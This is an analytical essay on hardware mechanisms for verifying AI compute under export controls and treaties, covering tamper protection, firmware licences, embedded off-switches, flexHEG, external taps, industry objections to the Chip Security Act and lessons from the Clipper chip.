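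Software cannot detect physical tampering, such as drilling, unless a sensor registers it. O'Gara and colleagues describe casings containing a fine electrical mesh, sensors that detect changes in resistance or capacitance, and radio waves whose reflections change if someone opens the casing. On detecting an intrusion, the device could erase its keys, blow fuses or even destroy the chip with a thin layer of reactive metal. A valid signature from such a chip is evidence that nobody has opened the casing in a way the sensors would detect.

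These sensors need power even while the chip is in a crate. Designers can put a battery inside the casing, or they can have the chip compute the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the casing. Drilling through the casing then changes the measurements, and the chip can no longer reconstruct the key. Engineers developed much of this protection for smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI accelerator gives off hundreds of watts of heat that the casing must let out. Tamper protection is the feature that depends least on new silicon, because manufacturers can put a casing around a chip of an existing design.

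The remaining feature is support for keys from more than one party. A chip could hold the public keys of several governments and require all of them, or an agreed majority, to sign before it accepted new firmware or permission to run. Server software can also require several signatures before it issues a licence, but if the chip itself accepts only one key, the holder of that key can bypass the server. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips should reject any update to their verification functions that several international parties have not approved. That would address the worry about firmware that Nvidia alone can sign. However, urgent repairs would have to wait for every required signature, and Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory among the unsolved problems.

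### Fixed hardware with changeable rules

A chip's circuits are fixed for its lifetime, and nobody designing a chip today can know what limits a future treaty will set. *Secure, Governable Chips*, the CNAS report that introduced the idea of "on-chip governance mechanisms" in January 2024, proposed putting only the means of enforcement in hardware. The rules would be in signed firmware that could be updated at regulators' request.

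The security module at the centre of the design would block outdated firmware and could also require a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would issue for each chip and renew periodically. If a treaty lowered the amount of computing that a developer could use without reporting it, the manufacturer would release firmware with the new limit, and chips whose owners refused to install it would stop working.

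CNAS treated verification and licensing as separate functions. For verification, the chip's user would prove a claim, such as how much computing a training run used or which dataset it was trained on, without revealing sensitive data. The licence would deal with users who refused to take part or had acquired the chip illegally. A government could also require chips to include the circuits but leave them unused until they were needed. This is useful to anyone who thinks a treaty is possible but not imminent, because the circuits cannot be added after a crisis has begun.

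CNAS proposed that governments start before perfect hardware was available, with licences in firmware on chips exported to places with a high risk of diversion. The next chips would be tamper-evident, so that an attempt to open them would leave marks an inspector could find. Later generations would resist tampering well enough to reduce the need for inspections. To pay for the development, CNAS suggested that the US Commerce Department promise chip companies continued access to certain export markets if they built in an agreed set of features. It also proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of current chips.

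The design depends heavily on one module and its firmware. An attacker who finds a reliable way to bypass the module can escape the restrictions on every chip where the bypass works, and whoever signs the firmware can change what the chips are allowed to do. Multiple signing keys would limit the signer's power. Protecting the module from physical attack is harder, and CNAS called it the main technical challenge.

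### From a firmware licence to thousands of switches

Petrie started with the quickest solution to the same problem, a 2024 design that needed no new circuits. A regulator would issue a licence, a small signed file stating the licence's serial number, which chip it was for and how many clock cycles it allowed. His example allowed 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. At start-up, the firmware would check the licence's signature and serial number, record the licence as used, and count down the cycles as the chip worked. At zero, the chip would stop until it received another licence.

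Petrie estimated that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that in the best case manufacturers could deploy it within a year. He relied on firmware signature checks, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite. Nvidia's product literature implied that the H100 had all three, but did not specify how much protected memory was free for recording used licences. Petrie expected hardware versions to follow in two to four years and designed the licence files to work with both firmware and hardware.

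A single successful attack at any of several points could defeat the firmware design. An owner might tamper with the wires that feed the cycle counter, disable the mechanism that halts the chip, or load altered firmware. In 2024, Petrie acknowledged that the design was vulnerable to physical attack, but thought the necessary equipment was expensive and the attacks were hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), he regarded these single points of failure as reason enough for a different design.

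The new design places thousands of small "security blocks" throughout the accelerator. Each block controls a minor but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work, such as an adder or a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. If a block stops receiving permission, the function it controls stops.

1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and generates a 128-bit random number, called a nonce.
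2. The chip collects the nonces and sends them out, probably through its owner, to whoever authorises its use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits, and adds to its allowance if the signature is valid.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

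A random nonce stops an owner from reusing an old licence. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion licences. The chance of a new nonce matching any of theirs is roughly 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. The blocks contain only public keys, so an attacker who takes one apart finds no secret to steal. The circuits that carry messages between the blocks and the outside world need little protection, because each block treats everything outside itself as untrusted.

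Embedded switches also disable a chip that its owner disconnects, because it receives no new licences and stops working when its current one runs out. A software check can only flag an unresponsive chip for someone to investigate. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that an honest owner's chips keep working through a network failure. A state that expelled the authoriser would also soon lose the use of its chips.

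To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Petrie would place the security transistors right beside those functions. Anyone trying to edit the transistors with a focused ion beam, a tool for rewiring finished chips, would then risk breaking the functions as well. Most such tools also can't resolve parts as small as those in a modern accelerator. An attacker could try to trick a block by briefly disturbing the voltage, but would have to succeed against thousands of separate circuits that run their checks at different, random times.

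A flaw in a circuit would affect all ten thousand copies of it, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs. Some blocks would use other kinds of cryptography, including kinds that resist quantum computers, and some would use none. In one design without cryptography, a block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence reveals 50 of them. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in the next licence. With a one-second delay per attempt, trying all the combinations would take about a year for a single block.

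The blocks appear to need little chip area. The most complex part of each is the circuit that checks signatures, which other engineers have built with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. Assuming four transistors per gate, Petrie estimates that a whole block would need about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. He gives no figure for power consumption or lost performance. Designers could put the blocks where there is slack in signal timing, which should limit any slowdown. But he concedes that fitting in thousands of them could complicate the chip's layout and that a faulty block could stop legitimate work.

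Petrie estimates the data traffic for nonces at about 10 kilobytes, apparently for one chip and one renewal, but 10,000 nonces of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes. His figure fits a chip with roughly 600 blocks. Either amount is trivial for an ordinary network. The traffic matters more in a data centre that its owner has cut off from the internet for security, because random numbers look just like encrypted data and could conceal a leak.

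Hardwiring the authoriser's public key prevents the manufacturer from substituting another, but it also prevents anyone from replacing the key in existing chips if a thief steals the matching private key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches so that a theft would expose only some of the chips, though each new key would require a change to the masks that print the chip's circuits. Requiring several parties to sign every licence is probably the better defence, since a thief would have to steal keys from more than one of them.

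The design is incomplete as a treaty check. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. He treats defending against a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious goal, but that is closer to what a treaty verifier would face. The switches control whether a chip may run, but they don't reveal what it ran. Petrie suggests that later versions might license only particular models or keep a signed log of the work each block allowed, but he leaves the design of both to future research.

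### What works on present hardware, and what exists only on paper

O'Gara and colleagues based their assessment on published work and an August 2024 workshop with researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy, so it reflects expert judgement rather than new tests. Current accelerators already have firmware signature checks, shielded areas for running code, and performance counters, which are enough to begin signing replies to location checks or to try out a licensing scheme. The H100 can also encrypt its traffic with the host processor in dedicated circuits. Verifying a whole cluster would probably need similar circuits on NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, and the workshop participants thought Nvidia might add them for commercial reasons.

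The harder parts to develop include meters that users cannot reset, memory that only a security module can write to, and clocks that an owner cannot slow down in order to save up licences and use them after they should have expired. Even the components that already exist need new testing, because attackers would have far more reason to target them if a treaty relied on them. O'Gara and colleagues also consider mechanisms less promising if they need major changes to accelerators, since such changes could take years to reach production, and they find methods that work on existing chips especially valuable. Their findings support starting research on new circuits early much more than they support waiting for those circuits.

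Ansari reaches similar conclusions from the published literature. He rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale and puts on-chip metering and embedded off-switches on the third step, "requires R&D". This step is for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He puts requiring several parties to approve a training run on the lowest step, "speculative". He considers physical inspection ready now and software location checks achievable in the near term. He observes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed. Where his sources disagreed, he took the more cautious rating, so a chip company with unpublished work might be further ahead than his ratings suggest.

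Ansari also compares three ways to build a meter. Adapting the counters that chips already have is cheapest but weakest, because firmware can access them. Petrie's scattered blocks provide redundancy but are exposed, with no single protected boundary around them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a separate processor in a sealed casing to supervise the accelerator. This design is easier to protect but again creates a single target. Ansari favours adapted counters for domestic regulation, where data-centre operators cooperate, and the sealed processor for international verification.

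Companies have already sold products with several of the functions that built-in verification would use. Apple's Secure Enclave, which CNAS (2024) calls highly reliable, lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on iPhones and MacBooks. IBM has sold cryptographic modules that erase their keys when someone tampers with them, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. These products show that such functions can work commercially, but not that they would withstand a government that owned thousands of the devices and was free to destroy some of them.

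The closest thing to a working demonstration for AI used a processor already on sale. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, and the security company Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model (Wired, 2024). The Future of Life Institute (2023) wrote that the security needed testing and improvement for some scenarios, and hoped that chipmakers would build better versions into future hardware.

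CNAS's architecture for a complete governable accelerator is a sketch, and Petrie's paper on embedded switches contains no prototype, simulation or measurement. Testing on real accelerators would be difficult without help from the companies that design them. O'Gara and colleagues propose starting with FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Researchers could use an FPGA to test whether a few hundred security blocks can renew their licences without interrupting a computation. They would have to manufacture some blocks and attack them to learn how hard the blocks are to edit at the scale of a modern accelerator.

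## The case for leaving accelerator designs alone for now

Most of the circuits described so far would have to go into an accelerator that Nvidia or a competitor designs and sells. Some researchers who want verification strong enough for a treaty would instead put the trusted hardware next to the accelerator, where it could also work with existing chips. Trade associations and some cybersecurity specialists would also leave the designs alone, but because they think it is too early for a government to require any such mechanism.

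### A guarantee processor beside the chip

The most detailed plan for trusted hardware beside the accelerator is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. The plan puts an accelerator and its memory in a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, a general-purpose processor that sits between the accelerator and the outside world. The guarantee processor can read everything that enters or leaves the accelerator, as well as some of the accelerator's internal state.

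Suppose a treaty limits how much computing may go into one model, and a company trains a model on 20,000 accelerators. Each guarantee processor records how much its own accelerator contributed. The processors then exchange signed and encrypted records, add up the total, and issue one signed statement that the run stayed below the limit. The verifier doesn't learn the exact total or any technical details of the model. In principle the accelerator needs no tamper-proof meter of its own, because the guarantee processor monitors the instructions the accelerator receives.

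Trying to open the enclosure erases the key that signs these statements. The circuit that erases the key is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the erasure remotely.

The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run if the model exceeds a set level of capability. As in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, the rules are in firmware, and the processor could block its accelerator if the owner failed to install regular updates, perhaps every three months. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of states acting together.

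Petrie and colleagues think that reporting without enforcement might be enough to hold an agreement together. In their simple game-theoretic model, an agreement would be stable if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, the parties put the risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10% or more, and they valued winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. At those limits, if losing is worth nothing, cheating is worth about 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.01, times as much as complying, so the two are close to equal. Verification can lower a cheat's chance of winning, because early detection leaves it less time to get ahead.

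Only some versions of flexHEG leave the accelerator's design unchanged. In one, a custom network card in an existing type of server could act as the guarantee processor for the whole server or a small group of servers. It would work with the accelerators' existing confidential-computing features, and locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras would provide physical protection. A network card can monitor only the traffic that leaves the server, so this version still relies on the accelerator's own security for what happens inside the server. Petrie and colleagues also suggest looking for processors already present in accelerator hardware that a firmware update could turn into guarantee processors.

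For new chips, they propose an open-source circuit design that a chip company could copy into its accelerator or make as a separate chip. Engineers could start from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for a silicon root of trust. A built-in guarantee processor could observe the accelerator more closely, but it would have to be ready before tape-out. Retrofitted hardware also takes time to develop and install, but it doesn't have to wait for the next accelerator. Petrie and colleagues write that an ideal flexHEG would be designed from scratch, but they recommend using existing technology and retrofitting existing chips and servers wherever possible.

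Little of this exists as hardware. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute in November 2024, and that an early prototype worked in a demonstration that month. The post also says that the technology was not ready for deployment and that no flexHEG projects were active when it was written. It cites weak commercial incentives as well, since security hardware is expensive to develop and earns little.

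Petrie and colleagues expected demand to come partly from US export controls, citing the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have required some data centres abroad to install extensive security measures from 2026. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. The other demand they expected, from companies that want to protect valuable models from theft, does not depend on that rule. Those companies might pay for encryption and attestation, but they have no obvious reason to buy a device that reports on their own training runs.

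Even a finished flexHEG could not detect how people use a result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for vulnerabilities, where the computation looks the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them. They also accept that some owners would have accelerators without guarantee processors, and that a state able to make chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing more of them.

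### Taps, power meters and people

A treaty verifier could gather still more of its evidence from outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research to examine how states could check rules on large-scale AI computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. It describes six layers of verification. One uses the chip's own security features, two use different kinds of external device, and three use different sources of information from people. A complete version of any layer should be able to verify compliance by itself.

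The verifier has to establish that the owner described the declared work truthfully and that the work followed the rules. It also has to rule out undeclared work, in data centres it knows about and in hidden ones.

A network tap copies the data that accelerators send to one another. Chips that share a large training run must exchange intermediate results throughout, so a tap can observe the run without access to the inside of any chip. Both sides would vet the tap. A small computing cluster that both could physically secure would then compare the traffic, including the small programs that the chips run, with what the owner declared. Baker and colleagues count flexHEG among the devices in this layer. They think some taps could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions would need new hardware around the accelerator. Nobody has yet shown how to prove from traffic alone that a cluster did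 only the declared work.

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power consumption, but they cannot show what a chip computes. The verifier therefore also uses a trusted cluster to rerun parts of each declared job and check that the results match. The verifier then compares the total computing that the declared jobs needed with the total that the power readings imply. If a data centre's power use implies 100 units of work in a month and the declared jobs account for 70, the owner has to explain the other 30.

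An owner could attack either half of this method. The owner might write code or prepare data so that a false account passes a partial rerun, or declare a job that runs inefficiently and use the spare capacity for secret work. To catch the second attack, the verifier needs a good estimate of how efficiently each job could have run and how much power it should have drawn. Baker and colleagues list both attacks as open research problems.

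The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They depend far less on new technology, and they can uncover a secret data centre that has no tap or meter. Their success is hard to predict because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A state can gather intelligence without the other side's cooperation, but may struggle to prove its findings to third countries.

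Baker and colleagues think chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any approach. But they do not rely on those features alone, because the chip's supplier may be untrustworthy and insecure chips might need replacing. External devices can monitor such chips, and the devices' designers can concentrate on security rather than speed. If three independent layers each missed 30% of violations, all three together would miss fewer than 3%. The technical layers are not fully independent, though, because taps and sensors would both send evidence to trusted clusters for analysis, and a state that compromised those clusters could weaken both.

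The paper's research list still includes open-source security circuits for AI chips and their adoption in leading products, so it is not advising chip designers to do nothing. Its co-authors expect that a determined state will be able to get around both the on-chip and the external technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. One of them, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, has also written separately about the limits of hardware-enabled mechanisms. The co-written paper recommends caution about any check that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggests that several parties should have to approve each enforcement action. That warning applies to flexHEG's optional rules as much as to an off-switch inside the chip.

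External hardware also has to suit many kinds of data centre. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip designs vary, as do the ways developers connect them. A tap for one company's network may be useless on another's, so engineers might have to repeat some of the work for each type of system. This weakens the claim that working outside the chip avoids the slow part of the job.

### The industry's objections to a mandate

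Chip companies object mainly to being legally required to build verification into their chips. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He argued that rushing complex and costly features into law could damage foreign customers' trust in American chips, and offered to work with Congress on other ways to stop chip diversion.

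The objection is strongest against purpose-built circuits. Nobody has tested thousands of embedded off-switches in a working accelerator, and a law requiring them would commit companies to an unproven design. The objection is much weaker against the minimum that the Chip Security Act might require. Early versions of the bill allowed site audits and company certifications, which don't involve an on-chip mechanism. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence are also evidence that some form of location check is feasible.

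Huizenga (2026), an amendment from the congressman who introduced the House bill, would have directed the Commerce Department to assess possible mechanisms in consultation with the public and develop incentives for companies to adopt them. Such a study would partly meet the demand for evidence before a mandate, but it would not satisfy companies that oppose tracking altogether.

Some companies see less need for a mandate. In October 2026 Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the diversion of controlled American products was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that about 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024. Whether that is insignificant depends on China's total capacity and on who gets the chips. A developer with 10,000 smuggled chips might gain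 a great deal even if the national total barely changed.

Trade groups also fear losing foreign customers. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, argued that government tracking would make all American AI products look like an extension of US power, and that Chinese competitors would advertise chips without tracking. He was particularly worried that the bill's latest version raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would report what customers were computing. He would rather the Bureau of Industry and Security got more money and staff. Industry executives repeated the warning about export deals in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*.

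The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that officials who cannot track chips will instead block sales to whole regions, and that those restrictions also drive customers towards Chinese suppliers. Recent events lend this some support. The Commerce Department said on 17 November 2026 that it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A location check may burden a data centre in Kuala Lumpur less than a ban would. But the argument works only if the government relaxes its restrictions on customers who pass the check, and a tracking requirement alone does not oblige it to do so.

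Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology have also disputed the claim that the bill would hurt American competitiveness, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*. They know well how diversion works in practice, but new tracking rules could also bring them business.

Security specialists worry that a mandated mechanism could make every chip less secure and slightly slower. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law points out that American and allied governments, hospitals and power companies would use the same chips as everyone else. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could learn where sensitive machines were, or shut them down if the mechanism could disable chips. Old chips might keep the flaw for years. The Center also expects the mechanism to use extra components and power, which would slow AI work a little. That slowdown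 is plausible for new circuits, but an occasional signed reply to a landmark server should take a negligible share of an accelerator's time.

The danger of shutdown depends on whether the law leads to kill-switches. The Center cited a passage in the Senate bill that required officials to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Act explicitly forbids kill-switches, but the text it quotes only rules out reading the Act as requiring them. A company could still add one, and a later law could require it. According to Infobae, Representative Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 under which advanced processors would have to verify an operating licence before connecting. Opponents therefore have some reason to expect more requirements to follow a location requirement.

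### Clipper's faults in silicon and in government access

The Center compares the Chip Security Act with Clipper, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 for telephones and other communications. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described how it worked in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Each chip had its own unit key, and the government held a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. Two chips encrypted a call with a temporary session key. Before the call began, they exchanged a Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the session key encrypted with the unit key. Police who tapped the line could record this field, get the unit key from the government, use it to decrypt the session key, and listen to the call.

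In 1994 Blaze, an AT&T researcher, found a flaw that let users escape government monitoring through the backdoor. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to decide whether an access field was genuine, so a random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could have a computer try random fields until one worked, and then hold an encrypted conversation that the government could not unlock. The Center says the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor, but it did not let strangers listen in.

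Clipper is therefore a useful warning for anyone designing a check that owners have a reason to defeat. The short checksum and the 80-bit encryption key length were fixed in the silicon, so the government could not repair the chips it had already supplied or lengthen their keys as code-breaking computers became faster. A verification circuit with a similar mistake would stay in data centres until the owners replaced the chips.

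*A New Approach to Software Key Escrow*, a paper from the period, gives two reasons why the government chose hardware anyway. Users could bypass software escrow fairly easily, and nobody had found a way to put a classified encryption algorithm into a widely used program. The risk of bypass applies to AI chips too, but secrecy is not a reason to build flexHEG in hardware, because its designers want everyone to be able to inspect it.

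Clipper threatened privacy because it gave the government access to keys, and building it in silicon made its design mistakes permanent. If the same escrow scheme had been written in software, programmers could have corrected the checksum and lengthened the keys. The government would still have held a store of keys that opened private conversations, and a thief or a corrupt official could have misused them. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) examined the risks and costs of any system that gives governments access to encryption keys, so its analysis did not depend on the chip. Without the escrowed keys, Clipper would have been an ordinary encryption chip with a key length that nobody could change.

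A location check that signs timed replies has neither of Clipper's faults if it runs in updatable firmware. It decrypts nothing, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund rightly gives as its main answer to the comparison with Clipper. But that answer covers only location checks done by software, while the Act's definition of a chip security mechanism also includes hardware. Workload reporting would be more like Clipper because it would reveal something about what customers do. An off-switch is also more like Clipper because an outside party holds the private key that licenses the chips. FlexHEG's guarantee processor has access to nearly everything the accelerator handles, so the design's safety depends on the encryption that keeps this data from outsiders and on who can approve new firmware.

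The Act would be more intrusive than Clipper because it would make some form of check compulsory for exported chips, whereas customers could refuse Clipper. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, replying to Blaze's findings in a 1994 statement, stressed that key escrow was strictly voluntary for the private sector. The Center notes that only one commercial phone ever included the Clipper chip.

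The comparison with key escrow is most useful as a warning about foreign customers. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of why key escrow failed, lists four causes from earlier research: wider public knowledge of cryptography, legal challenges to encryption rules, disagreement within the US government, and companies' fear that escrow would limit their growth abroad. Researchers have done little to establish how much each mattered. The fear about growth abroad closely resembles the chip industry's present complaint. A foreign buyer may distrust a chip that reports to the US government, even if it reports only its location, and moving the mechanism into software would not remove that distrust.

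## How strong the check must be, and against whom

A check that would expose a smuggler within days might have no effect on a government. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and argues that the defences a chip needs depend on the setting. A covert opponent has to defeat the check unnoticed, so the risk of marking the casing may deter him. An open opponent doesn't mind being noticed, so only a chip that stops working will hold him back.

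A smuggler moving some servers has money, a few technicians and a reason to hurry. A company running a large data centre has skilled engineers and complete control of the host computers, but its staff might talk and it has a business to lose. A state has laboratories and years of access to the chips, and it can ruin hundreds of them while learning how to open one.

The table compares five kinds of check against these opponents. "Signed firmware" means firmware on the chip that signs the reply to a timed challenge. Nobody has tested most of these combinations, so the verdicts are partly inferred.

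| Check | Smuggler | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in agent | No. He never installs it. | No. A company with something to hide declines. | No, for the same reason. |
| Required agent | Useful if silence has a price. | Weak. Engineers can forge whatever the chip does not sign. | No. |
| Signed firmware | Enough to show location, but he can disconnect the chip. | Enough for location, with inspections. Not yet enough for use. | No. A laboratory may extract the key. |
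| Purpose-built silicon | Adds little to a report. Valuable as an off-switch. | Adds trustworthy meters of use. | Probably necessary where inspectors cannot go, but unproven. |
| Secure enclosure | Adds little unless opening it disables the chip. | Strong, with random inspections. | Useful with inspections, unproven alone. |

### The smuggler and his customer

Diversion can happen quickly. US prosecutors allege that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. About $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). If those servers had reported daily, investigators might have been warned while much of the equipment was still on its way. A rule that allowed 60 days for a first report would have alerted them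 only after the equipment had gone.

A smuggler could hire a programmer to forge the output of an ordinary agent. He probably could not extract the keys needed to answer signed challenges, but he can disconnect the chips. They will train models just as well without reporting, so circuits that only make the report harder to forge do little to stop him.

A location report has to withstand the smuggler. An operating licence would deal with disconnection, but it would have to withstand the smuggler's customer, who may keep the chip for years and have a far better laboratory. The customer might be able to exploit the single points of failure in Petrie's firmware design. So even in export control, new silicon may matter a great deal if officials want smuggled chips to stop working.

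### The company that stays put

A large data centre is hard to move, and its owner may not want to move it, but customers abroad can still rent its chips. TecnoAndroid points out that a chip's location does not show who is using its computing power. A chip in Kuala Lumpur can sign a true statement that it is in Malaysia while a customer in Shenzhen rents it, and no location check, in software or silicon, would reveal that customer. The US Commerce Department's rules on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, are meant to stop companies getting round the export controls by using chips in third countries. Avellar suggests searching corporate records for concealed owners and comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business.

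If a company has to report how much computing it did, an ordinary software agent offers little protection, because the company's engineers can write a false version once and install it on 20,000 machines. Signed firmware would force them to attack the chips physically, with technicians handling thousands of boards. CNAS thinks tamper-evident chips could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

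With random sampling, those visits can detect widespread tampering by examining a small share of the chips. Suppose the company has tampered with 1,000 of its 20,000 chips and every attempt leaves a visible mark. An inspector who examines 60 chips at random has a probability of 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%, of finding at least one that was tampered with. If the company has tampered with only 200, the inspector needs to examine about 300 for the same chance. A secure enclosure could supply the marks without a new accelerator design. The company's meters are a harder problem, because an intact chip can still give a false total if its user can reset the counter.

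### The state

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that well-resourced states will try to subvert an agreement. They identify the chip's private key as the main weakness of a remote location check and doubt that existing chips are secure enough against such states.

For the near term, they propose letting inspectors into data centres. Inspectors could start immediately, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Remote checks would spare a state those visits and might reveal no more than a chip's general location. On this view, better silicon would make verification less intrusive, but states willing to admit inspectors could begin without it.

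Sampling takes more work when a state has a very large stock of chips. If it has tampered with 10,000 out of 5 million, an inspector would have to examine about 1,500 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A state could also expel the inspectors and leave the agreement openly. Marks on a casing would then be useless, and only chips that stopped working could still restrain it. Petrie and colleagues say that flexHEG devices must resist tampering even by states, but no one has yet built one that has passed a test of that resistance.

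### When no report arrives

How useful a missing report is depends on the response to it. Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a GPU, as Jacobs notes, so a chip that stops reporting keeps working, and Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for its owner.

Honest owners will miss reports too. In April 2026 the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre ended its contract and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Any tenant that loses its site has to unplug its machines and may need weeks to install them elsewhere. If ordinary faults also kept one chip in a thousand offline on a given day, 100,000 chips would produce 100 missing reports. Officials could ask for advance notice of moves and concentrate on suspicious patterns, such as 500 chips at one site stopping their reports on the same night.

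The response also has to hurt the owner. Refusing further deliveries would hurt a cloud company that wanted next year's chips, but not a shell company that never planned to order again. Losing a deposit if the chips disappeared would hurt both. Avellar stresses that verification methods detect violations but do not enforce the rules, so someone has to investigate. A video walkthrough is cheaper than a visit, but the owner can stage it, perhaps with AI-generated footage.

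In an agreement between states, the verifier could presume that a party refusing to cooperate has broken the agreement. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation takes this approach. The agreement could also define refusal itself as a violation. Because a single missing report might be innocent, they propose escalating responses. The verifier could first ask for an explanation and then investigate the site, apply more intrusive checks there, demand a temporary shutdown of the cluster, or impose a partial penalty. They would count switching off an optional security feature as tampering.

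Hardware can make a gap in the reports easier to investigate afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that can only go up, and does so with every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. When the chip reconnected, the verifier could read the counter to learn whether the chip had been running other firmware or had been switched off. An ordinary software agent can't provide that evidence, because the owner can delete it and reinstall it later. An electricity meter outside the chip would show this less precisely, but would require no new circuits.

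Licensing can also work without giving a foreign verifier an off-switch. In another arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, a few of the state's own chips would approve all licence requests, and the verifier would monitor every message to and from them. The verifier would know about the state's chips because they would still need licences to run, but it could not refuse those licences. The state would need spare approving chips in secure places in case someone sabotaged the first ones.

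### Six reasons to doubt the hardware

Signed firmware and purpose-built circuits both depend on security hardware in the chip. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to trusting that hardware, four of which they consider inherent in building secure high-performance chips. The other two concern the industry's record and practices.

Security hardware has a mixed record. Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated leading companies' security hardware several times. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have all had failures in secure boot, which is supposed to let a device start only with approved code. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies, but that number is hard to interpret because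 people who search harder find more flaws. The iPhone's record is more encouraging, since publicly known ways around its secure boot now work only on phones that their owners have not updated for several years.

Chip companies' security practices are also weak. Hardware-security academics told Baker and colleagues that these companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia said at the time that it had no bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Companies with such programmes rarely offer more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw. A government trying to hide a training run could easily outbid them.

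Performance is another obstacle. An accelerator has to do its ordinary work as well as the checking, and a chip that is slower or reaches the market later may lose sales. One hardware-security expert interviewed for the paper said it was "very difficult" to persuade companies to give up performance for security.

The verifier may also distrust the chip's designer or factory, a problem mainly between rival states. After delivery, the chip sits in a building its owner controls, where tamper-evident cameras could deter physical attacks and secure design could limit digital ones. However, a rented data centre in a third country might have neither protection.

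The last obstacle is that hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues warn that a flawed security feature could mean replacing millions of chips. They cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, not counting installation or lost work.

Governments would have to pay for all those replacements only if an agreement depended on the flawed chips and had no other means of verification. Otherwise, they could use other verification methods or keep the chips out of sensitive work. Revoking the chips' keys would stop a verifier from trusting false reports, though the owner would keep the computing power.

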